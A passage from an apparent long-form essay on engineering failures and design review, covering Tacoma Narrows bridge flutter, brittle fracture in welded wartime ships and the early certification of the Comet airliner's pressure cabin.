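The Toll Bridge Authority decided to fit fairings to the girders rather than drill holes in them. In Larsen's simulations, replacing the solid girders with perforated ones kept the vortices from forming and raised the critical wind speed several times over.

### Why the twisting started when it did

Some researchers have looked for the cause in the structure itself. In *Torsional instability in suspension bridges* (2015), Arioli and Gazzola modelled the bridge without wind and found that heaving, once violent enough, can suddenly turn into twisting. This would explain why the motion changed so abruptly, which the chairman of the Toll Bridge Authority saw through a surveyor's instrument. The mathematician P. J. McKenna had earlier proposed a model in which the hangers, the vertical cables that hold up the deck, go slack as one side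 rises. Green and Unruh object that Farquharson, who was on the deck during the twisting, reported that the hangers were not slack.

Song and colleagues tested the structural explanation by putting Arioli and Gazzola's equations into a simulation that also calculated the airflow. They started with a motionless bridge in a wind of 18 metres per second (40 miles per hour). The deck began to heave, and then the twisting grew and became the main motion. When they switched the wind off partway through, the twist stopped growing. When they kept the wind on but prevented the deck from heaving, it still twisted.

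In the simulation, the twist also took hold when the heaving contained 0.85 million joules of energy, about a hundredth of the 82 million that Arioli and Gazzola's windless model requires. The real bridge was probably heaving harder than the simulated one, but still well below that threshold. Using the masses in the simulation, a three-foot heave at 38 cycles a minute would contain only about 6 million joules. Together these results are strong evidence that the wind drove the twist.

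The simulation doesn't explain why the bridge took so long to twist. It gives a critical wind speed of 18 to 20 miles per hour, and other studies since 1941 have found similar values, yet the bridge stayed fairly calm in much stronger winds in October. *The collapse of Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, a conference abstract, calls the gap between the tests and the actual wind speed a "mystery". The timing on the last day doesn't match either. In the simulation, the twisting overtook the heaving after a little more than a minute, but the real deck had been heaving since about six in the morning and began to twist at ten.

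The diagonal ties at mid-span may help explain when the bridge collapsed. The two halves of the span twisted in opposite directions, and the ties would have resisted that motion until the band holding them slipped. The 1941 inquiry found signs that the ties were under very high stress before then. Song and colleagues' simulation leaves out both the ties and structural damping, and they acknowledge that omitting damping may exaggerate the growth of the twisting. If the ties were holding back a deck that was already unstable, the slipping band explains the timing of the collapse but not its underlying cause.

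### What aircraft engineers knew

By 1938 aircraft engineers had been dealing with flutter for two decades. According to Scanlan, wings, tails and bracing wires had fluttered on aircraft of the First World War, and researchers in Britain and Germany were working on the theory in the 1920s. By the late 1930s engineers had firm mathematical descriptions of flutter in thin wings, including one that Theodore Theodorsen published in the United States in 1935.

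Theodorsen's theory did not suit the Tacoma deck. It describes a thin wing at a small angle, with air flowing smoothly along both surfaces. The deck had an H-shaped cross-section, with a solid girder standing up at each edge, and the air separated from the surface at the upwind girder. Engineers call such a shape a bluff body. For a thin plate that only twists about its middle, the theory predicts air forces that damp the motion, so a reviewer who had applied it to the twisting deck might have been wrongly reassured.

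This mistake was still easy to make after the collapse. In 1948 Friedrich Bleich of Columbia University analysed the Tacoma failure using Theodorsen's theory, which Scanlan considered "clearly misapplied" to that kind of deck.

A closer precedent came from electrical engineering, where J. P. Den Hartog explained in 1932 why power lines coated with sleet leap up and down in a steady wind. As the line moves, the wind meets it at a different angle, and for some shapes the resulting change in lift pushes the line further in the direction it is already moving. This is negative damping on a bluff shape, though the motion is vertical rather than twisting. Arioli and Gazzola also list earlier bridges that twisted, including the Brighton Chain Pier, which failed in 1836, and the bridge at Wheeling.

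Nobody in 1938 could have calculated the critical speed of the Tacoma deck with any confidence, but an aircraft engineer would probably have asked how the air forces change when the deck moves, and could have suggested measuring them. The inquiry published Dunn's results less than five months after the collapse, so the means to measure these forces already existed. According to Song and colleagues, the inquiry's model of a short length of deck gave a critical speed that later work has confirmed, but its 1:234 model of the complete bridge did not give a reasonable value, so a reviewer who had ordered only the small complete model might have been misled.

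There is weaker evidence that the bridge engineer David Steinman knew before the collapse how to save the bridge. He wrote to politicians and engineers afterward explaining how he could have saved it, according to Invention & Technology's *A Bridge That Didn't Collapse*. But he wrote with hindsight, and he had wanted a part in the project and not been given one.

### From stiffer bridges to tests of the deck's shape

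The 1941 inquiry called for more experiments and theory, and did not claim to understand the air forces fully. Yet it had "no doubt" that engineers already knew enough to build a safe suspension bridge of any practicable span, and it expected further research mainly to make bridges cheaper. In practice, engineers went back to stiff decks. The 1950 replacement bridge has open trusses 33 feet deep, four times the depth of the old girders, and according to Griggs its roadway includes open grating that lets the wind through. Engineers also added stiffening trusses to the Bronx-Whitestone Bridge in the 1940s.

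A deep truss was a sensible precaution while the mechanism was still unclear, because it resists movement whatever the cause. But it is heavy and expensive, so designers had a reason to find out how much stiffness a bridge needed. In 1942 the head of the federal roads agency set up an advisory board on suspension bridges at the request of engineers in the field, according to *Aerodynamic Stability of Suspension Bridges* (1955).

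Farquharson and his colleague Vincent kept testing models of short deck sections in the wind tunnel, including one of the Golden Gate Bridge. Scanlan reports that this model, like Tacoma's, was strongly unstable in twist. The bridge had by then been in service for more than a decade. Its owners added horizontal bracing beneath the deck around 1955, but in 2002 Scanlan still considered its stability in a crosswind only marginally acceptable.

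From the late 1960s Scanlan and his students turned these tests into a general method. They mounted a rigid model of a short length of deck on springs in a wind tunnel, set it moving and recorded how quickly the motion grew or died away at each wind speed. The results are numbers called flutter derivatives, which describe how the air forces respond to the deck's motion. For a deck that only twists, the important one is usually written with the letter *A* and the subscript 2. It determines the wind term in the equation of motion:

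*a* = ρ*B*⁴ω*A*₂/(2*I*)

where ρ is the density of air, *B* is the width of the deck and *I* is its rotational inertia per unit length. A negative *A*₂ means that the air damps the twist. Flutter begins when *A*₂ is positive and large enough for *a* to exceed *b*.

Engineers can test a small model in place of a large bridge because *A*₂ depends mainly on the shape of the deck and on the ratio *U*/(*fB*), where *f* is the frequency of the twist. For the Tacoma shape, the critical value of this ratio is about 4, with estimates published between 1941 and 2022 ranging from about 3.5 to 4.4. On the day of the collapse, the ratio was about 8. Engineers can put the measurements from the test into a computer model of the whole bridge, with its weight, stiffness and natural frequencies, to calculate the critical wind speed. *Mark Ketchum's Bridge Aerodynamics Page* describes current practice as moving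 toward this combination of model tests and computation.

### What a wind tunnel can establish about a new deck

A test of this kind can show whether a proposed shape has negative damping and at roughly what wind speed, and it can compare several shapes before anyone orders steel. It doesn't require a full theory of the airflow, because the model is tested in real air. For the Akashi-Kaikyo Bridge in Japan, then the longest suspension span in the world, Scanlan reports two studies that predicted the response of a 1:100 model of the whole span to within 10 per cent. This agreement is better evidence that the method of calculation works than that models behave like real bridges.

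That second question is harder because air does not scale down with the bridge. Its behaviour depends partly on the Reynolds number, which compares the flow's momentum with the effect of its viscosity, or stickiness. For a small model in a slow wind tunnel, this number can be thousands of times too low. Engineers usually argue that this makes little difference for a deck with sharp edges, because the air breaks away at the edges anyway. Scanlan called this assumption mostly unverified. The simulation by Song and colleagues also relies on it, since it used a Reynolds number of 10,000 when the real one was about 3 million. The good agreement on Tacoma's critical speed suggests that the assumption works for that shape, but is weaker evidence for a rounded or box-shaped deck.

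The standard analysis also assumes that small effects add together, which is only approximately true of a bluff deck. It works well for small vibrations, so it can find the point at which flutter begins, but it is much less useful for predicting how far the deck will twist after that.

Engineers also have to decide which wind problems to look for. According to Scanlan's *Modern approaches to solution of the wind problems of long span bridges*, research from the 1960s expanded beyond flutter to problems such as buffeting, in which gusts shake the bridge, and torsional divergence, in which the wind twists the deck steadily in one direction until it gives way. Early tests measured the deck's heaving and twisting, but its sideways sway also turned out to matter on some very long spans. Including sway raised the full set of flutter derivatives to 18.

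A bridge's surroundings can also affect how it behaves in wind. The state planned a second bridge at Tacoma, which opened in 2007, with its deck only 61 metres from that of the 1950 bridge. Either bridge could disturb the wind reaching the other, which a test of one deck alone could not have shown. *Tacoma Narrows 50 years later*, by Irwin, Stoyanoff and colleagues, describes how they studied the local wind and tested models for interference between the two bridges.

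## Welded ships that broke in two, 1941 to 1947

During the Second World War, American shipyards built nearly 4,700 merchant ships with welded steel hulls. About a fifth of them cracked, and a few broke in two, one while moored in calm water. The steel failed by brittle fracture, in which metal cracks suddenly with almost no stretching first. The hulls were strong enough by the usual calculations, and the steel had passed the usual tests.

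### A riveted design in welded steel

The most common type was the Liberty ship, a slow cargo carrier. The US Maritime Commission, which was responsible for merchant shipbuilding, began the programme in early 1941. According to a Senate special committee's report, *Investigation of the National Defense Program* (1944), the design came from an old British tramp steamer. British yards had built that ship by fastening overlapping steel plates with rows of rivets. The Americans changed little except the joints, which they welded, melting the edges of the plates together so that the hull became one continuous piece of metal.

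Welding saved weight, because the plates no longer overlapped, and it suited mass production. The first Liberty ship took 244 days from keel laying to delivery. By June 1943 the average was a little over 50 days, and one yard delivered a ship in eight days. Most of the yards were new, because Navy work filled the old ones. They hired shipfitters who knew little about welding and welders who knew little about ships, and they had no record of earlier welded ships to guide them.

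The Liberty ship kept the square corners of the old ship's cargo hatches, the large openings in the deck. Stress in the deck has to pass around a hatch, so it is higher at the corners. Engineers call such a local rise at a hole, corner or notch a stress concentration. The steel was also the kind mills already made for riveted ships, because there was no time to research one better suited to welding.

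The same programme produced T2 tankers, which carried oil in tanks and had no large cargo hatches. TWI's *Schenectady T2 tanker*, a case history by a British welding research organisation, counts 2,580 Liberty ships and 530 T2 tankers. People often confuse the two. For example, a UNC Charlotte case study lists the Schenectady, the best-known T2, as a Liberty ship.

### Who approved the ships

The American Bureau of Shipping, a classification society run by shipowners, shipbuilders and operators, approved the design. Insurance contracts made its certificate important to any merchant ship. The Bureau reviewed the plans, inspected the steel, kept inspectors in the yards and examined each finished ship. The Maritime Commission also had inspectors, but the Senate Special Committee found that they were often too lenient and that their superiors did not always support them.

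Stricter inspection would have caught some bad welds, but the steel would still have passed. The standard test pulled a smooth bar slowly until it broke, and measured how strong the steel was and how far it stretched. When a smaller tanker, the Capitan, broke in two in 1948, its steel met the standards for both. When the yard bought that steel, "notch sensitivity was not recognized as an important factor", according to the covering letter to *Investigation of Fracture in the T1 Tanker Capitan* (Williams and Meyerson, 1949). Slowly pulling a smooth bar in a warm laboratory did not show how a flawed plate would behave in freezing weather.

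Naval architects calculated the strength of the hull by treating it as a long beam. If a wave lifts the middle of a ship, or if most of the weight is at the ends, the ends droop and the deck stretches, which is called hogging. They calculated the stress in the deck and compared it with the strength of the steel. Investigators later confirmed that this method was valid and that the ships were strong enough overall. The calculation was correct for the loads it covered, as the one for steady wind had been at Tacoma.

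### The night the Schenectady broke

Cracks had appeared in welded ships before the first famous failure. On a cold morning in February 1942, a welder on the unfinished Ocean Justice watched cracks spread through the ship, according to *US built merchant ship structural failures* (Sinclair, 2008), an online summary of Peter Elphick's book *Liberty*. About a dozen serious fractures followed on other ships between November 1942 and mid-January 1943.

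The Schenectady was the first ship from a new yard in Portland, Oregon, run by Henry Kaiser's company. Late on 16 January 1943, a few days after finishing its sea trials, it was lying at the dock in still water when it broke with a bang that could be heard a mile away. The air was at about −3°C and the harbour at about 4°C. The crack ran across the deck, down both sides and through the internal walls and bottom girders. As the ship folded, its ends sank and its middle rose clear of the water. Only the bottom plates held the halves together.

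According to TWI, the crack started at a defective weld in the deck, where a detail of the design concentrated the stress. The calculated stress in the deck as a whole was only 68 megapascals (MPa), roughly a third of the stress needed to stretch ordinary ship steel permanently. In March another T2, the Esso Manhattan, split in moderate seas at the entrance to New York harbour.

In April 1943 the Secretary of the Navy set up a Board of Investigation with one member each from the Navy, the Coast Guard, the Maritime Commission and the American Bureau of Shipping. Two of the four members came from organisations that had ordered or approved the ships.

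### How cold steel cracks from a notch

Steel normally stretches before it breaks, because layers of atoms in its crystals slide past one another. This sliding blunts the tip of a crack and absorbs energy. In ordinary steel, the layers slide less easily as the temperature falls. When the steel is cold enough, the stress at a sharp crack tip pulls the crystals apart before the layers have slid much, and the crack runs through the plate at great speed. This change, called the ductile-to-brittle transition, happens over a range of temperatures that differs from one batch of steel to another.

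A notch makes brittle fracture more likely by concentrating the stress. The metal around the notch also keeps the steel at its root from narrowing as it stretches, which makes it even harder for layers of atoms in the steel to slide past one another. A steel's resistance to cracking from a notch or flaw is called its notch toughness, and engineers can learn very little about it from a standard strength test, which uses a smooth bar.

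In the Charpy test, a heavy pendulum swings down and breaks a small notched bar, and the height of its swing afterwards shows how much energy the bar absorbed. Engineers break bars from the same plate at a series of temperatures to find where the energy drops. After the war, researchers tested plates from the fractured ships this way. TWI reports that the results matched how cracks had started, spread and stopped in service, and that by the early 1950s engineers were using 20 joules (15 foot-pounds) as the dividing line for judging whether a plate was at risk of fracture. But when mills changed the alloying elements or the grain size, a plate could absorb more than 20 joules in the test and still be at risk.

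After the war, engineers also learned to calculate how long a crack could be before it ran. For a crack through a wide plate,

*K* = σ√(π*a*)

where σ is the stress in the plate away from the crack, *a* is half the length of the crack, and *K* measures how intense the stress is near the tip. The crack runs when *K* reaches the toughness of the steel, *K*c. The critical half-length is therefore

*a* = (*K*c/σ)²/π

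The values in this example are illustrative and were not measured on a Liberty ship. Suppose the stress is 100 MPa. A tough plate with *K*c = 150 MPa√m could tolerate a crack with a half-length of about 0.72 metres, or about 1.4 metres in full. A brittle plate with *K*c = 50 MPa√m could tolerate a half-length of only about 0.08 metres, or 16 centimetres in full. Because toughness is squared in the formula, a third of the toughness gives a ninth of the crack length. The toughness of a single plate can fall from the first value to near the second when the temperature drops from that of a summer day to that of a winter night.

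At the Schenectady's deck stress of 68 MPa, the brittle plate in this example could still tolerate a crack about 34 centimetres long, which is much bigger than an ordinary weld flaw. But the sharp corner in the design raised the stress around the bad weld. If it tripled the stress there, the critical crack length would fall to about 4 centimetres. This estimate is rough because the raised stress fades a short distance from the corner, but it shows how a flaw, a sharp corner and cold steel could together break a ship that would have survived any one of them alone.

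The Capitan broke in two in late December 1948 while under tow from Savannah to Baltimore. Williams and Meyerson, of the National Bureau of Standards, traced the fracture to a steel bar along the upper edge of the hull. A bump from a mooring post or something similar had left small cracks in the bar where two welds had made the metal brittle. Corrosion inside the cracks showed that they were old, and there was no sign that fatigue had enlarged them.

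The ship had sailed with these cracks until a day of rough seas when the air temperature fell from 69°F at noon to about 35°F near midnight. The cold made the exposed steel less tough. It also made the upper edge of the hull contract while the parts below, warmed by 78°F water, did not, which added to the tension where the cracks were.

### What the rivets had been doing

Riveted hulls used much the same steel, had the same square hatch corners, and could also crack. But a crack usually stopped at the edge of a plate, because the next plate was a separate piece of metal. The Senate Special Committee compared a riveted ship to a patchwork quilt, in which a tear ends at the edge of its patch. Hogging stretches the deck lengthwise, so the dangerous cracks run across the ship. In a riveted deck they met a seam at the edge of every row of plates, but a welded seam is solid metal, and cracks ran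 straight through it.

Riveted seams could stop cracks, but shipbuilders had overlapped and riveted plates simply because that was the usual way to join them. The seams are an example of unintended protection, a feature that prevents a failure it was not designed to prevent. The deep trusses on older suspension bridges are another example.

Reviewers can easily miss unintended protection because it isn't listed among a part's purposes. A riveted seam was supposed to hold the plates together and keep the water out. A good weld does both better and is lighter. A reviewer who compared the two joints on those purposes would have approved the change, and the long, mostly successful record of riveted ships would have made the steel and the hatch corners look safe too.

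British trials give the clearest evidence that the rivets' real advantage was stopping cracks. According to Sinclair, investigators measured a welded ship and a riveted sister ship in still water and found only minor differences in how they responded, although many shipbuilders believed that a riveted hull relieved stress by giving a little at its joints.

Riveted ships also cracked. The Senate Special Committee lists ships that had cracked before the war, including the riveted liners Leviathan and Majestic, where both the deck and the top row of side plates cracked. The shipbuilding profession had published a detailed account of that damage in 1930. But most riveted ships survived their cracks, so the cracks looked like a repair problem.

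### Bad welding or bad steel

Investigators first suspected the welders, with good reason. The Board reported in June 1944 that yards had generally ignored their planned welding sequences when these slowed production. The sequence matters because a weld shrinks as it cools. If a yard finishes the bow and stern first and then forces the plates amidships to fit, the shrinkage leaves permanent stress in the hull.

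Cracking rates also suggested that some yards were building ships badly. According to the Senate Special Committee, 8 of the 116 Liberty ships from one of Kaiser's California yards had cracked, compared with 10 of the 19 from a yard in Alabama, though both yards built the same ship from the same kind of steel. But the ships sailed in different waters, and cold may explain part of the gap. Of the 679 incidents on all types of welded ship by May 1944, 424 happened between December and March.

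Shipyards improved. Ships delivered after June 1943 had 9.4 incidents per hundred, compared with about 31 for earlier ships. Better welding probably explains some of the drop, but the newer ships had also been through one winter at most.

Other evidence pointed to the steel. In Sinclair's account, the cracks usually ran through the plates rather than along the welds. The broken edges fitted back together, so the metal had hardly stretched. Welded ships from British yards had fewer fractures, and British steel generally contained more manganese in proportion to its carbon, which makes steel tougher in the cold. Yet samples from the cracked plates kept passing the standard tests.

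Constance Tipper, a metallurgist at Cambridge, started work on the problem in 1943, according to The Independent. Magnificent Women, a history of women engineers, says the Admiralty Ship Welding Committee had wanted someone to investigate fractures in welded ships. Tipper found that below a critical temperature, ship steel breaks in a brittle way instead of stretching. The North Atlantic was cold enough to put the ships at risk, according to Cambridge University Engineering Department's *Constance Tipper*. Tipper also devised what is now called the Tipper test, which uses a specimen with notched edges to predict how a steel will behave at its service temperature.

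Both the steel and the welding contributed to the fractures, although short biographies often present Tipper's work as proof that only the steel was at fault. Her work explains why a crack could run through a plate at low stress, but not where the crack started. According to TWI, half of the fractures in T2 tankers started in welds that were not near any sharp feature of the design. Welding also removed the seams that would have stopped the cracks. Tipper was not the only person thinking about cold steel, since the Board had listed its behaviour among the possible causes by June 1944.

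The US Navy's *Final report of a Board of investigation* (1947), dated July 1946, combined the two explanations. Cushing (2016) reprints its conclusions in *In defense of Henry J. Kaiser's WWII ship quality*. The Board attributed the fractures to notches and to steel that was sensitive to notches at the ships' operating temperatures. It found that the existing specifications did not exclude such steel. It also concluded that locked-in stresses "do not contribute materially" to the failures, contrary to one of the main early suspicions.

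### Counting the fractures

Published figures for the fractures differ widely, mostly because some are totals of ships and others are totals of incidents. One incident could involve several fractures. The most serious category, Group I or Class I, covered ships that were lost or had a dangerous crack in the main deck or outer hull.

| Count | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 510 incidents, 103 in Group I | 2,158 Liberty ships, to 1 May 1944 | Senate Special Committee |
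| 970 ships | Ships with fractures, out of 4,694 welded merchant ships of several types | TWI |
| 972 ships, 1,442 incidents | About 5,000 Maritime Commission ships, to 1 April 1946 | Sinclair |
| 2,504 fractures | Individual fractures, to 1 August 1945 | UNC Charlotte |
| 127 ships | Ships with a Class I fracture, to the end of the war | UNC Charlotte |
| 132 failures | Class I failures, to 17 March 1946 | Sinclair |
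| 25 ships | Ships whose main deck or bottom fractured completely | Cushing |

By the Board's count, about 21 per cent of the ships had a fracture and about 0.5 per cent had a complete one. A lecture transcript, *WWII Welded Merchant Vessel Structural Failures (Fleet-Wide)*, divides the 25 complete fractures into 24 across the deck and one across the bottom. Eight ships were total losses, and 26 people died, 11 of them when the Liberty ship John P. Gaines broke in half in late 1943.

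Newspapers at the time made the problem seem less serious. *Liberty Ships Praised Despite Welding Flaws* (New York News, 1944) reported that 3 per cent of Liberty ships had cracked. The Senate committee found that 21 per cent of a group of 1,655 had suffered at least one incident. The newspaper's figure may include only serious cracks.

The Board also classified the 2,504 fractures by cause. According to UNC Charlotte's summary of work by the historian Christopher Tassava, poor workmanship alone caused 25 per cent, workmanship and design together caused another 20 per cent, and the remaining 55 per cent came from designs so poor that perfect workmanship would have made little difference. These categories cover all the fractures but leave out the steel, so they seem to explain what made the notch but not why the plate failed to resist it. Even so, the figures are evidence against the popular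 story that careless welders broke the ships.

### What people knew before the ships were built

In 1921 A. A. Griffith, an engineer at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Britain, explained why glass breaks so easily. A growing crack releases energy by relieving the strain in the material around it, but creating its new surfaces takes energy. Once the crack is long enough, growth releases more energy than it uses, and the crack runs. The longer the crack, the less stress it needs to run, as in the formula for *K*.

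Griffith's theory worked for glass but could not be applied directly to a ship. In steel, far more energy goes into stretching the metal near the crack than into making new surfaces. The theory did not include this stretching energy, and engineers extended it to metals only after the war. A reviewer who read Griffith's work in 1941 might have learned to worry about cracks but could not have calculated a safe crack length. Theodorsen's theory of flutter was similarly hard to apply to the Tacoma deck.

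A more direct warning came from Belgium, where a welded bridge of ordinary steel at Hasselt broke suddenly and collapsed in 1938, but it was easy to treat this as a problem for bridge builders. TWI compares the bridge with the Schenectady because both showed the importance of joint design and weld quality. Newnham College's *Constance Tipper (NC 1912)* notes that the fault in the ships' steel had appeared once before, in a catastrophic bridge failure, probably the one at Hasselt.

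The Charpy test was available, and notched bars cut from the ship plates would have shown that some plates became brittle near freezing. But nobody knew how much energy a plate needed to absorb in the test to be safe in a ship until researchers tested plates from ships that had broken.

Metallurgists had a test for notch toughness, Belgian bridge engineers had seen a welded structure snap, and shipowners had seen decks crack, but nobody had put this knowledge together for welded ships. Wider consultation might have led someone to request notch tests or rounded hatch corners. It probably would not have led anyone to predict confidently that ships would break in two, since, by Sinclair's account, even researchers who knew they were looking for this did not reproduce the cracking in a laboratory until 1944.

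Because there were many ships, the pattern was easier to find than it would have been with a single bridge. The Board's investigators asked ships' masters to report cracks, and the reports soon linked the cracks to cold weather and to certain parts of the ship.

### Crack arrestors and tougher steel

In August 1943, before it had a full explanation for the fractures, the Maritime Commission instructed yards to round the hatch corners. Yards also stopped welding the deck to the ship's sides and instead joined them with riveted angle bars, called gunwale bars, so that a crack in the deck could not run down the side.

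From early 1944 yards added a second kind of crack arrestor. Workers cut a long lengthwise slot in the deck and covered it with a steel strap, riveted to the deck on both sides of the slot. A crack crossing the deck would stop at the slot, while the strap carried the load across. MacCutcheon, Windenburg and Smith's patent *Method and means for arresting the cracking of the plates of welded ships* (1949) also recommends a round hole at each end of the slot, to keep the slot from starting a crack. The inventors filed it in May 1945 and wrote that the causes of the cracking were "not entirely understood".

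The arrestors restored the protection against spreading cracks that riveted seams had provided unintentionally. They are a form of fail-safe design, in which a structure still carries its load after one part breaks. Like the deep trusses on the second Tacoma bridge, they were useful before anyone had settled how the original failures happened.

UNC Charlotte reports that no ship with crack arrestors failed in service before the war ended. Sinclair estimates that yards fitted them to about 1,000 Liberty ships already built. At the average rate for the whole fleet, those ships would have had about 27 Class I fractures. The comparison is not quite fair, because the ships had the arrestors for only part of the war and yards were making other improvements at the same time. But even a quarter of the average rate would have meant about seven fractures, so luck is unlikely to explain why there were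 none.

Arrestors could limit a fracture but not prevent it. The letter on the Capitan calls them "admittedly only a defensive solution" and says that research had found no other remedy for existing ships. New ships could have better steel. *Structural Integrity in Merchant Ships* describes periodic changes to ship design, fabrication and steel specifications since the war, all intended to prevent brittle fracture. Classification societies now grade ship steel by toughness and require notched-bar tests for the tougher grades.

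The older steel remained at sea for many years. The T2 tanker Pendleton broke in half in February 1952, and *Structural Integrity in Merchant Ships* discusses two more brittle failures in the 1970s. The Ship Structure Committee's *Ship Fracture Mechanisms Investigation* (1990) examined 16 recent fractures and warned that the industry could not treat brittle fracture as a problem of the past. It added that small cracks, including fatigue cracks, often lead to large ones if nobody finds them.

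### The case for the wartime ships

Many historians and engineers defend the ships as a success. In the first half of 1942, the United States lost merchant ships to enemy attacks faster than yards could replace them. The Senate Special Committee estimated that 1,419 Liberty ships had carried about 30 million tons of cargo by the start of 1944. The Board judged that yards could not have built ships this quickly without welding. Cushing argues that the ships' overall safety record was impressive, and that people build war equipment to last only as long as the job requires.

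The ships also saw heavy service. Crews loaded them in a hurry, they often came home nearly empty and riding high in the water, and a captain in a slow convoy could not change course to avoid a storm. Admiral Emory Land, who headed the Maritime Commission, told the Senate committee that, according to incomplete records, more riveted ships than Liberty ships had failed completely. He also claimed that welded ships survived bombs and torpedoes better. He was defending his own programme, and his comparison of totals means little unless we know how many riveted ships there were and how long each had served.

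Delaying construction for a year in 1941 to research steel would have left Britain and the other Allies short of ships at the worst moment of the war, and would almost certainly have led to more than 26 deaths.

Nobody had identified the risk of fracture when the first ships sailed. The Maritime Commission accepted it in 1943, when it knew about the fractures and kept building while it made repairs. Even then, people disagreed about who should bear the risk. In 1944 the Senate committee recommended that Liberty ships not carry troops or hospital patients except in a very great emergency. By then 22 had been converted to carry troops, and another 235 had been fitted out to carry 300 to 500 prisoners of war each.

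Wartime urgency does not justify every part of the ships' design. Tougher steel was hard to get and good welders took time to train, but rounded hatch corners required neither, and the yards introduced them in 1943 while still building ships at close to record speed.

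## The Comet: two approvals before the cause was known, 1946 to April 1954

Unlike the wartime shipyards, which did not test their steel for brittle fracture, De Havilland, the British company that built the Comet airliner, tested a cabin for fatigue. The result persuaded almost everyone that the Comet was safe. The British authorities certified it to carry passengers in early 1952. In March 1954, ten weeks after a Comet fell into the sea near Elba for unknown reasons, they let the fleet return to service. Sixteen days later, another Comet fell into the sea near Naples.

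Most of the evidence about these decisions comes from the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955). Lord Cohen, a judge, led the inquiry with three expert assessors. In October and November 1954 they heard from the people who had designed, approved and operated the Comet.

### A cabin for 40,000 feet

De Havilland had built only military aircraft during the war, and it did not want to return to the civil market with another conventional airliner. It had several years' experience with jet fighters and owned a company that made jet engines. Design work began in September 1946. In January 1947 the state airline, British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC), and the Ministry of Supply agreed to buy the aircraft without waiting for a prototype. The first prototype flew in July 1949.

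Jet engines made the Comet fast, but it could carry a profitable load over a useful distance only if it was light and cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners. The air there is too thin to breathe, so the cabin had to be pressurized. At 40,000 feet, the cabin air was at the pressure normally found at 8,000 feet.

The difference between the pressures inside and outside the cabin, which the engineers called *P*, was 8.25 pounds per square inch (lb/sq in), about one and a half times the figure then in general use. It pushed outwards on each square foot of the cabin wall with a force of nearly 1,200 pounds. This load increased as the aircraft climbed and decreased as it descended, so the metal stretched and relaxed once in every flight, and repeated stretching of this kind can cause fatigue.

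De Havilland knew it was going beyond previous experience. According to the Court, it used well-established design methods but decided to test every part of the cabin structure thoroughly. It also recognised what Downer calls the problem of relevance, and accepted that tests alone were not enough.

### The Air Registration Board

The Air Registration Board was responsible for approving the design. Parliament had allowed the Minister of Transport and Civil Aviation to delegate the technical side of aircraft safety to the board, which wrote the rules, examined new types and advised him whether to issue a certificate of airworthiness. Lord Brabazon chaired it. Like the American Bureau of Shipping, the board was partly run by the industry it regulated. Of its 18 members, four represented aircraft builders, four operators and four insurers.

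The Board had a technical staff of about 125, of whom about 84 did inspection work. It left most of the detailed inspection to the manufacturers' own inspectors and checked that their system worked. At the inquiry, some people argued that inspectors should answer directly to the Board. The Court rejected this because it thought the manufacturer had to remain responsible for the quality of its product. Closer inspection would not have corrected the Comet's main weakness, since high stress around the windows was part of the design.

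The Board sometimes accepted departures from its rules if it was satisfied that the aircraft would still be safe. Manufacturers of new types often worked to stricter standards than the rules required, as de Havilland did with the Comet's cabin.

### Why a strong cabin seemed safe from fatigue

The British rules required a cabin to show no sign of permanent deformation at the proof pressure, and allowed the metal to reach the limit of its strength at the higher design pressure. The International Civil Aviation Organisation had the same requirements, and Britain also applied them to its military transport aircraft. De Havilland went well beyond both pressures.

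| | British rules | De Havilland's practice |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure the cabin must survive undamaged | 1⅓*P* (11 lb/sq in) | Tested to 2*P* (16.5 lb/sq in) |
| Pressure used to design the structure | 2*P* (16.5 lb/sq in) | 2½*P* (about 20.6 lb/sq in) |

The company built two large sections of cabin for these tests. The front section was 26 feet long and had typical windows, hatches and a door. The centre section was 24 feet long and included the large opening for the wing structure.

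One of the company's two reasons for its stricter figures was the risk that a window, door or hatch would fail and let the air out quickly. Experience had shown this risk to be serious, so the company tested many window panes to very high pressures.

De Havilland's other reason was fatigue. The Court recorded in paragraph 18 of its report that de Havilland believed a cabin that survived 2*P* undamaged would not fail by fatigue in service. The Air Registration Board and other experts believed this too. They were treating a proof test, which applies a single load above the working load, as evidence of how the cabin would withstand thousands of smaller loads.

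The belief had a sensible basis. The closer a repeated stress is to the stress that would break the metal at once, the fewer repetitions the metal can survive. If a cabin could hold 2*P* without damage, the ordinary flight load was at most half of what it could bear, which seemed low enough for a long life. The company wanted the cabin to last about 10,000 pressurised flights, or ten years. Machine parts commonly have to survive millions of loads, so 10,000 may not have seemed many.

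But fatigue cracks start at the most heavily stressed points of a cabin, and the stress there cannot be worked out from the pressure the whole cabin can hold. De Havilland had estimated the stress near the window corners at 28,000 lb/sq in, less than half the metal's strength of about 65,000, but this was an average over two or three inches of skin. The company did not think any calculation could give the peak value reliably, so it relied on tests. It mounted panels about three feet square, each with a window, on a steel pressure box, and a panel withstood nearly 20 lb/sq in. Measurements made after the accidents indicated a much higher stress at the very edge of the skin.

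De Havilland also pressurised the front section about 30 times to between *P* and 2*P*, and another 2,000 times to slightly more than *P*. It intended these tests to show that the cabin was a sound pressure vessel rather than to measure how well it resisted fatigue. Even so, the Court thought the tests added to the company's confidence.

The rules did address fatigue, but only in general terms. FAA's lessons-learned account of the accidents, *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, cites a British rule, listed in a 1948 edition, that the chance of a disastrous fatigue failure in the main structure must be "extremely remote". The rule covered the right mechanism, but the requirements for pressure cabins specified only static tests, in which the pressure rises once and holds. The proof test seemed to make a separate fatigue test unnecessary, so a reviewer could look at the result for 2*P* and consider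 both the general rule and the cabin requirements met.

The Minister issued the first full certificates in early 1952, and the Comet began carrying passengers on 2 May.

### The 1953 fatigue test

By then aircraft engineers had begun to worry about fatigue, but mainly in wings. Between 1949 and 1951 they came to realise that an aircraft's main structure does not last indefinitely, after turbulence had broken the wings of some transport aircraft unexpectedly early. They learned to estimate how often gusts of each strength occur, and began routinely testing wings under repeated loads. De Havilland tested the Comet's wing in close cooperation with the Royal Aircraft Establishment (RAE), the government's aeronautical research centre at Farnborough.

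Engineers who took wing fatigue seriously did not apply the same test to cabins, partly because a wing meets many gusts in a flight while a cabin is pressurised and depressurised only once. According to the Court, until about the middle of 1952 nobody had realised that a pressure cabin might need more protection against fatigue than the static tests gave it.

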